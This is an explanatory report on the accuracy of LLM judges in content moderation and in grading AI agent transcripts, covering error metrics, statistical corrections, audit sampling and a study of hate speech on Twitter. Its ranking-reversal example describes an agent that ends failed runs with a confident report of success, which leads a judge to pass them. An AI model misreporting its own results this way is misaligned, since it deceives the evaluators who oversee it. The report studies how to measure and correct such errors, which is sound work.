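# LLM judges for content moderation and agent transcripts: how accurate they are and what human review they need

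## What an LLM judge does and how its mistakes are counted

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt; ChatGPT runs on one. An LLM judge is an LLM used to give a verdict or a score on something that a person or another AI system has produced. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function that takes an item and its context and returns a verdict. The context might be a rulebook, a grading guide or a few worked examples.

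Social media platforms use LLM judges for content moderation, which means enforcing rules about what users may post. The judge can make the first decision on a post, before any person looks at it. Developers and testers of AI agents use LLM judges to score transcripts. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its transcript (many papers call it a trajectory) is the full record of what it did. Both groups use LLM judges because they have more material than people can read.

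### Moderation: from a policy and a post to a label

The process starts with a written policy, often thousands of words long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Each policy defines its labels, explains the reasons for them, and sets out detailed rules and exceptions.

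Software then combines an instruction, the policy and the post into a single prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt of this kind at Meta that also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a label, either "violation" or "no violation". The system also compares the probability the model gave to "violation" with a threshold. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the balance of errors they want on a batch of labelled examples.

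Some judges return more than a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that applies whatever policy the user supplies. In one example, the model judges a post that compares a protected group to animals. It returns a violation verdict, the numbers of two rules, the word "high" for confidence, and a one-sentence explanation. OpenAI also advises policy writers to provide for escalation, in which the judge passes ambiguous cases to a human reviewer.

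According to the same guide, the model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but in early tests the best length was 400 to 600. Meta's full text is more than twice as long as even the larger figure. Someone would have to split or condense it, and a judge given a condensed version would be applying that rather than the rules users can read. Shorter policies may not be better, though, since Majumdar and colleagues got better results when they added detailed enforcement rules to the bare label definitions.

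The advantage of this arrangement, according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), is that a platform can change its rules by editing the prompt, without new training. However, *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter the decision on the same post.

### Transcript scoring: from a long record to a grade

According to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a typical transcript contains the task instruction, the agent's running commentary, its tool calls and the tools' output. The institute, a British government body that tests AI models, says its transcripts are usually dozens of pages long. In one study, it collected 6,390 transcripts from agents attempting hacking exercises, and many were as long as a novel.

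To score a run, a judge needs the task, the transcript and a grading guide. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had judges answer three questions about agents that use websites: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. One answer does not determine the others. For example, if a user asks for one product and the agent also buys several irrelevant ones, the run is marked for side effects whether or not it counts as a success.

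Other judges look for a particular fault. In an example from the AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect Scout, a software library for reading transcripts, the judge answers yes or no to whether a badly configured test environment stopped the agent from finishing its task. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, list the other forms a score can take: a graded category, a count, a point on a scale, or a preference between two transcripts. They say the prompt should state plainly that the job is to grade, because models sometimes start performing the task in the transcript instead. It should also require citations of specific lines, because models sometimes report content that isn't there.

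A judge rarely receives the whole raw record. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared six methods for scoring agents that operate smartphones. One gives the judge only the last screenshot and a description of the elements on it. Another gives it every screenshot, with red dots where the agent tapped, and a third relies mainly on a text list of actions and screen elements. Each method can run on different underlying models, or backbones, so a figure for "an LLM judge" describes a specific combination of backbone and evidence.

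A transcript may not contain all the evidence a judge needs. For example, an agent may write that it has saved a file, but only opening the file can confirm this. A survey by You et al. classes this as a basic limit of judges that work from a fixed text. The survey also covers newer systems that query files, databases or live web pages before giving a verdict.

### Classifiers, guard models and the four stages of moderation

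Automated moderation is much older than LLMs. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) traces it from keyword filters and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files, to machine-learning classifiers. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and can only sort posts into the categories it learned, so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. Platforms often train a separate classifier for each policy.

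Guard models fall between classifiers and general LLMs. Meta and Google made Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, respectively, by training LLMs further for safety labelling, chiefly to screen chatbot inputs and outputs. Sources disagree about how flexible these models are. OpenAI's guide calls both "prebaked", with fixed definitions of what counts as unsafe. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, say Llama Guard can follow a new policy given in the prompt. When Majumdar and colleagues tried this on Bluesky posts, a Llama Guard model did much worse than the general model it came from, even with the full policy in the prompt, which favours OpenAI's description.

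An LLM judge that reads the policy afresh each time is the most adaptable of these tools, but not always the most accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. LLMs are also slow and expensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that leading models cost cents per call, too much for a platform that makes billions of decisions a day, and that a model needs to answer within about a tenth of a second to filter posts in real time. OpenAI's solution is to run small, fast classifiers first and pass only the content they select to its LLM.

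Kath and colleagues, who work at Google, divide a moderation system into four stages and find LLMs in all of them:

- **Labelling.** LLMs label raw posts or write synthetic examples, which then train other detectors.
- **Detection.** LLMs decide whether live content breaks a rule. On large platforms they typically handle the grey areas, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, that cheaper models get wrong.
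- **Review and appeals.** LLMs summarise evidence for human moderators and draft explanations for users.
- **Auditing.** LLMs attack the system to find weaknesses and search its past decisions for bias.

First-pass moderation is part of detection, but errors in one stage can affect others. Kath and colleagues warn of circular bias, in which labels from an LLM pass that model's biases on to the next system. They cite research in which models trained mainly to follow instructions flagged too little abuse, while models trained on human feedback about their answers flagged too much. If a platform used the same LLM for labelling and auditing, the audit would probably miss the labelling errors. When a fast classifier screens content first, any violation it misses never reaches the LLM, so testing the LLM alone makes the whole system look more thorough than it is.

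### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 posts come in, that 10 of them break a rule, and that an LLM judge flags 12.

| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Judge lets it through | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The four permitted posts in the top row are wrongful flags, and the two violations in the second row are missed violations. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of violations that the judge flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 in this example. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are violations, here 10%. That is higher than most platforms would see. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts to be unsafe.

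Simple accuracy looks better than any of these. The judge is right on 94 posts out of 100. But a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 90, so the figure says little about skill. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 12% of posts and 10% actually break the rules, so by chance the judge's label and the correct label would both be "violation" for 1.2% of posts (0.12 × 0.10) and both be "permitted" for 79.2% (0.88 × 0.90). Chance agreement is therefore 80.4%. Observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

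Kappa and raw agreement can rank judges differently. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. The raw agreement is lower than in the table, but the kappa is slightly higher.

If a judge is well *calibrated*, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. This matters for escalation because an obvious rule is to send the least confident verdicts to people. Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities from their moderation models bunched near 0 and 1. The model writes its reasoning before its label, so the text already contains the conclusion when the model gives the label. The probability then measures how well the label fits the reasoning rather than how likely the post is to break the rule. One of their remedies was to generate several separate lines of reasoning about the same post and average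 the results.

A "positive" is a violation in moderation but a success in most transcript studies, as Wang and colleagues state. A false positive in moderation is therefore a wrongful flag, which means the judge was too harsh and somebody may lose a permitted post. In transcript scoring it is a wrongful pass, which means the judge was too lenient and a failed run counts as a success. A judge with high precision and low recall is thus lenient as a moderator but strict as a grader. Lù and colleagues made precision their main measure because developers may train new agents on the runs that a judge approves, and every wrongful pass would put a failure into the training data.

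There are exceptions, mostly where the judge's task is to find faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs and measured recall as the share of faults found. Recall alone can mislead. One judge received only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. Its recall on those types of fault was still between 34% and 76%, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often.

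### When the human labels are wrong

All these measures compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels, which are human verdicts treated as correct, but people make mistakes too. In the earlier example of 100 posts, a perfect judge would flag exactly the 10 violations. If the human labellers missed two of those and wrongly marked two permitted posts as violations, the perfect judge would score 80% on both precision and recall against their labels. A judge that made the same four mistakes as the labellers would score 100% on both, although its true precision and recall would be 80%.

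Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they test a new scan against an imperfect diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that measured accuracy can come out too low or too high, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients. In *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, where both rest on unreliable expert readings, uncorrected accuracy figures came out too low, by an amount that varied with prevalence and the experts' kappa. For LLM judges, accuracy figures that are too high are at least as much of a concern, because a model that learned from a platform's past decisions is likely to repeat the mistakes in them.

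Researchers usually report how well their annotators agreed. Two annotators of Bluesky posts in the study by Majumdar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled their disagreements. Annotators who read transcripts to judge whether an agent had succeeded agreed 89.3% of the time in a subset that Lù and colleagues had labelled twice, and 88.4% of the time on average in the study by Wang and colleagues. Both transcript teams resolved disagreements by discussion, which should make the final labels better than any one person's. Nobody knows by how much, so a difference of a few points between two LLM judges may not mean much.

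Some of this can be fixed in transcript scoring, because many of the questions have a factual answer. Dubois and colleagues think one careful annotator can be enough to tell whether a tool call succeeded. To judge something like harmfulness, they want several raters, ideally ones who haven't seen the judge's output.

Moderation has more questions of the second sort. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators had given labels including "hateful" and "offensive". Choosing between those two labels accounted for 42.6% of the disagreement among annotators. Models trained on the data were over 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on those the annotators agreed on. The same judge will therefore score higher on a test set full of clear cases than on one full of borderline cases.

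Who the annotators are also matters. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reviews evidence that people's backgrounds and beliefs shape what they call hate speech, including a study in which amateurs applied the label more often than experts did. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 text summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so such differences needn't come from carelessness, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the LLM did. Rating summaries is very different from judging hate speech, but a platform faces the same problem if its own reviewers differ from the panel in a published test, because the judge's agreement with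 that panel may not carry over to them.

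## What arithmetic alone says about rare violations and imperfect judges

How far to trust a judge's verdicts depends on how common violations are as well as on the judge's error rates. With the same error rates, a judge can be right in nearly all of its flags on one set of posts and wrong in most of them on another where violations are rarer. Effects like this follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any model.

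### Rare violations

Most posts on a large platform break no rule. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.29% of tweets on one day in 2022 were hate speech. Suppose a judge reads a million posts with that share of violations, finds 90% of the violations, and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts.

- 2,900 posts break the rule, and the judge flags 2,610 of them.
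- 997,100 posts are permitted, and the judge flags 9,971 of them.

That makes 12,581 flags, of which 2,610 are correct, so precision is about 21%. Almost four flags in five land on permitted posts, although the judge decides 99% of permitted posts correctly. The general formula is:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × wrongful-flag rate)

Here the wrongful-flag rate is the share of permitted posts that the judge flags. If recall stays at 90% and the wrongful-flag rate at 1%, precision depends only on prevalence:

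| Prevalence | Violations per million posts | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 2.7% | 27,000 | 24,300 | 9,730 | 71% |
| 0.29% | 2,900 | 2,610 | 9,971 | 21% |

A test set in which half the posts are violations would therefore make this judge look almost perfect. Kappa also depends on prevalence, falling from 0.89 when 10% of posts are violations to 0.33 when 0.29% are.

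To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the judge could wrongly flag only 290 of the 997,100 permitted posts. That is a rate of about 0.03%, or one thirty-fourth of the original 1%. Raising the threshold for a flag would lower this rate, but also recall.

The table assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one set of posts to another. But borderline posts cause more errors, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts in a difficult test might wrongly flag a much smaller share on the live platform. Measuring that share requires a test on a representative sample of the platform's posts.

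Low precision also matters less if a person checks each flag before the platform acts on it. In the example, reviewers would read 12,581 posts instead of a million, and about one in five would be a real violation. If the platform removed every flagged post without review, it would take down 9,971 permitted posts.

### Why raw success rates are biased

Failed agent runs are usually more common than hate speech, so low precision is less of a problem in transcript scoring. Transcript scoring is usually meant to estimate how often an agent succeeds, and the share of runs that a judge passes is a biased estimate of that rate.

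Two error rates determine the bias. *Sensitivity* is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, which is another name for recall. *Specificity* is the share of failed runs that it fails. If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.85, the judge passes 90% of successes and 15% of failures. For an agent that really succeeds 30% of the time, the judge reports:

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.375, or 37.5%

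Running the judge on more transcripts does not help. It only gives a more precise estimate of 37.5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the same equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.375 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.75, which gives back 30%.

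*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to LLM judges and shows that raw success rates are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. With the error rates above, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a true success rate of 60%. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time scores 22.5%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82.5%. The judge's errors also shrink differences, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as 7.5 points.

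*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two peer reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true overlap is about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw overlap of around 20%, and correcting for the judge's errors changed it by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human had raw overlaps of 5% to 8%, which the correction changed more. By the formula, a raw 5% becomes about 2%.

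When violations are rare, a small error in measured specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. The moderation judge above flags 1.26% of posts when 0.29% are violations, and the formula recovers 0.29% if the platform correctly measures the judge's specificity as 99%. If the platform measures 99.5% instead, the formula gives 0.85%, nearly three times the true rate, and if it measures 98.5%, the result is below zero.

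### How sure a corrected figure can be

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a *calibration set*, a batch of items that both people and the judge have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes it. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

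√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)

Here p is the observed rate among n judged runs, t is the corrected rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of successes and failures in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 runs and people label a random 200 of them, finding 60 successes and 140 failures. The corrected rate is 30%, plus or minus 6.4 points at 95% confidence. The raw rate is 37.5% with a margin of only 0.9 points, so its interval would miss the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

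The 200 human labels alone would also have given 30% plus or minus 6.4 points, so the judge added nothing in this case. A condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must score above about 85% on both before this correction can beat the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, but a small model was good enough on an easier benchmark.

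Weak judges do so badly because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J makes any error in the numerator a third larger at J = 0.75 and ten times as large at J = 0.1.

Correcting a judge's counts with error rates measured on other data can also give wrong estimates. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in part of an image-recognition benchmark. Correcting the counts with error rates from other sets of images gave estimates ranging from 42% to 87%, compared with 48% when the error rates were measured against human labels.

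### How a lenient judge reverses a ranking

A judge's bias can affect two agents differently, which matters when evaluators want to know which agent is better. Suppose that agent A succeeds 30% of the time and agent B 35%. A tends to end its failed runs with a confident report of success, so the judge passes 15% of A's failures but only 5% of B's. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both agents.

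- A's reported rate is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 37.5%.
- B's reported rate is 0.90 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 34.8%.

B is five points better than A but appears almost three points worse. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on A widens the apparent gap to 3.7 points, with A at 30% and B at 26.3%. The order comes out right only when each agent's figure is corrected with error rates measured on that agent.

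*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered multiple-choice biology questions, and two LLM judges assessed their reasoning without seeing the final answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Using Qwen's error rates to correct both models widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model produced intervals too wide to be useful.

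The judges in that comparison were poor, and a low J gives some warning of that. But in mathematics, where J was moderate and did not clearly differ between the models, the raw scores of two practically tied models still differed by about four points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

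### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity at all. It takes the judge's average over all the runs and adds the average difference between human and judge on the runs that people have labelled:

estimate = judge's average on all runs + average of (human label − judge label) on the labelled runs

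In the running example, the judge passes 37.5% of 10,000 runs. In the random sample of 200, it passes 75, but people find only 60 successes. The human count is lower by 15 out of 200, or 7.5 percentage points, so the estimated success rate is 37.5% − 7.5 points = 30%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this method for single answers, whole conversations and agent transcripts.

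A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that depends on how informative the judge is:

estimate = human average on labelled runs + weight × (judge's average on the other runs − judge's average on labelled runs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. If the judge is useless, the best weight is near zero.

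Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference gives tighter estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same random sample. Their variance formulas give these margins for the running example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate on 10,000 runs | 37.5% | ±0.9 points |
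| 200 human labels alone | 30% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 30% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% | ±5.1 points |
| The same with the best weight | 30% | ±4.5 points |

Without the judge, it would take about 395 human labels to match the last row, so the judge nearly doubles the value of the 200 labels. That saving is modest, but there may be little more to gain. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. Developers testing their strongest model often have no judge more accurate than that model. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

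Rare violations reduce the gain further. With the moderation judge from the first example, 1,000 random human labels provide only as much information as about 1,230 would without the judge, however many posts it reads, because most of its flags are wrong.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three conditions for the method:

- **The labelled items are a random sample of the items in question.** Appealed posts are not, because users choose which decisions to appeal. When the reason an item has a label depends on the right answer, even an estimate from human labels alone is biased.
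- **The judge has not learned from those labels.** Song and colleagues found that reusing a model's training data to measure its errors made confidence intervals too narrow. Rewriting a judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 labels, then using the same 200 to correct it, should cause the same trouble.
- **The judge has the information it needs for every item.** If some transcripts have lost their screenshots, the judge's verdicts on them are not comparable with the rest.

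The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it depends less on random sampling. Suppose the 200 labels come from last month, when the agent succeeded 60% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The judge's two kinds of error cancelled out last month, so the average difference between human and judge labels was zero. Prediction-powered inference would therefore leave this month's 37.5% unchanged, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 30%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found in tests that the correction's bias stayed near zero when the mix of good and bad answers changed, although the correction was less precise than the study's alternative method.

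Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels. They estimate the rate that the labellers would have reported if they had read everything.

### Audit samples

Platforms and evaluators also need to know what a judge has let through. Suppose a platform draws 300 posts at random from those its judge passed, and reviewers find no violations. If 1% of all the passed posts were violations, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The platform can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 10,000 missed violations in a million passed posts. The *rule of three* generalizes this to an upper limit of roughly 3/n after n checks with no misses.

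That limit is far too loose for rare violations. The moderation judge in the first example misses 290 violations among 987,419 passed posts, a rate of 0.03%. If a judge flagged nothing at all, the rate would still be only 0.29%, and a random sample of 300 passed posts would contain no violations 42% of the time. A clean sample of 300 is therefore weak evidence that a judge works.

To show that fewer than 0.03% of passed posts are violations, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 passed posts and find no violations. Even the judge in the example would probably fail this test, since a sample of that size would contain about three of its misses on average. Precision takes far fewer reviews to measure. Checking 300 of the judge's flags would put it at 21%, give or take about five points. A platform that audits only its flags can therefore estimate fairly well how many of them are wrong,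 but it learns almost nothing about the violations it misses.

The rule also applies to a judge's recall. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. Reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations. The automated quality gate had flagged none of them, so its recall for such defects was at most about 13%. (The gate did not use the LLM judge's quality scores, which had picked up some of the problems.) Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot be used here, because with sensitivity at 0 and specificity at 1 the formula is zero divided by zero, and that only human review could reveal the defects.

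Auditors can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating on suspicious items. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) does this when an updated model replaces an old one. People label only cases where the two models disagree, and a judge can direct them to the disagreements that look worst. A biased judge wastes labels but does not invalidate the result, provided that each disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection and that the system decides whom to ask before it receives the answer. An auditor of passed posts could similarly sample high-scoring posts more heavily and weight the results to compensate. Reading only high-scoring posts would miss any violations that the judge scored low.

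*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their guarantee if auditors decide when to stop by looking at the results. If the true miss rate is 1%, a sample of 300 contains no misses about 5% of the time. A team that keeps drawing new samples until one has no misses has a 22% chance of getting one within five attempts. The team can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using the paper's intervals, which are designed for continuous checking.

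### Panels of judges

If one judge errs too often, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose that three judges each err on 10% of items, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If five judges each err on 10% of items and their errors are independent, their majority vote errs on less than 1% of items. Correlated errors reduce this gain. If three judges all err on the same 10% of items, their majority vote also errs on 10%. If all three err on the same 8% of items and their remaining errors are independent, each judge still errs on 10% of items overall, and the majority vote errs on about 8.1%.

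LLMs do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the reference label. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

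Kohli converts the shared errors into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method to combine them, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. A panel would score higher on clearer material, although the judges' errors could be just as correlated. In a test where judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, the panel was again worth only two votes.

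In moderation, adding a second judge could cut wrongful flags. Suppose the platform in the first example acts only when two judges agree, and both have 90% recall and a 1% wrongful-flag rate. If their errors are independent, they jointly flag 2,349 violations and only about 100 permitted posts. Precision rises from 21% to 96%, while recall drops to 81%. If the second judge instead repeats half of the first one's wrongful flags, about 4,986 permitted posts are still wrongly flagged and precision is only 32%, even with the same 2,349 correct flags. Both models could easily make the same mistake on posts that quote a slur to condemn it, for example.

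Shared errors also weaken the common practice of sending cases to people when judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. Escalating only the cases where judges disagreed would have missed all of these errors.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method for estimating error rates from several imperfect judges without any human labels. The method requires the judges' errors to be independent once the true answer and measurable features of the item, such as its difficulty, are taken into account. The paper recommends using human labels instead when they are available and that assumption is doubtful. Kohli allowed for the difficulty of each item and still found strongly correlated errors, which makes the assumption doubtful for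 panels of LLMs.

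## Tests of moderation models against human labels

A large random sample of a platform's posts can show how precise a judge would be in use, but labeling it is expensive because people must read thousands of ordinary posts to find a few violations.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues labelled the largest sample of this kind. They drew 540,000 original tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, about a month before Twitter (now X) changed owners. The sample covered eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. A hateful tweet attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality. An offensive tweet was abusive or profane but did not attack a protected group, and the hate speech policy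 allowed it. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50, and the lead researcher rechecked every tweet that any of them had called hateful.

On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day in total. At that rate, a typical user would see one roughly every two days.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The data do not show how many of the other 20% were removed by Twitter and how many were deleted by users. After adjustment for differences between tweets and authors, hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear, and adult content 17 points. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, but the sample contained too few violent tweets to rule out a difference of less than about 15 points.

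These removal rates reflect Twitter's choices as well as the limits of its software. To test what software could do, Tonneau and colleagues ran three kinds of model on the labelled tweets: widely used open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective API (a service that scores text for toxicity), and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. No threshold gave the classifiers both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, which was given a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples, reached high recall only at very low precision. A platform that used any of these models without human review would therefore remove a lot of permitted speech or leave much of the hate online.

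The result for GPT-5.1 comes from a single prompt, which called for a yes-or-no answer about the text, without images or the rest of the conversation. The prompt counted subtle negativity towards a group as hate, while the annotators' definition, as the paper summarises it, required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. Some of the wrongful flags may therefore come from the prompt's broader wording. OpenAI has since released newer models.

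### Ranking tweets for human reviewers

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. If 2,900 of a million tweets were hateful, reviewers could find about 1,450 of them by reading the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets, compared with about 500,000 tweets in random order. Only about one in 22 of those high-scoring tweets would be hateful, so the scores are better suited to triage, in which software chooses what people read and people make the decision, than to automatic decisions. The scores came mostly from Perspective. GPT-5.1 gave no scores, so the study does not show how well an LLM would rank the same tweets.

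Tonneau and colleagues then simulated triage at Twitter's scale. They ranked tweets by hate score multiplied by a measure of early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). Simulated moderators worked down the list at 100 tweets an hour each, with three reading each tweet. The researchers took the number of moderators from a report Twitter filed in 2023 and assumed that 31% worked on hate speech.

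With that staffing, moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages, with early engagement used as a proxy for exposure. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter cut staff between the day of the tweets and the report, so it may have had more moderators in 2022 than were included in the simulation.

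The researchers also estimated what it would cost to prevent 80% of exposure, and compared this with the largest fines that regulators could impose:

| Tweets covered | Yearly cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English, worldwide | 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $66 million | 10% of global turnover (UK Online Safety Act) |
| German, worldwide | about $21 million | €50 million (Germany's Network Enforcement Act, since largely replaced) |
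| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million | 10% in the UK, 6% in the EU |

If one moderator reviews each tweet instead of three, and each moderator reviews 200 tweets an hour instead of 100, the estimated cost for all eight languages falls from 7.9% of revenue to 1.3%. But the estimates cover only wages, not management, training or computing. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before more people see it. Since the study's own annotators often disagreed, real moderators would miss some.

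Preventing exposure to hateful tweets is cheaper than finding them all because most have almost no audience. Two-thirds had no engagement in their first ten minutes, and the 11% with the most engagement received 80% of the total. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets in the eight languages would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of exposure.

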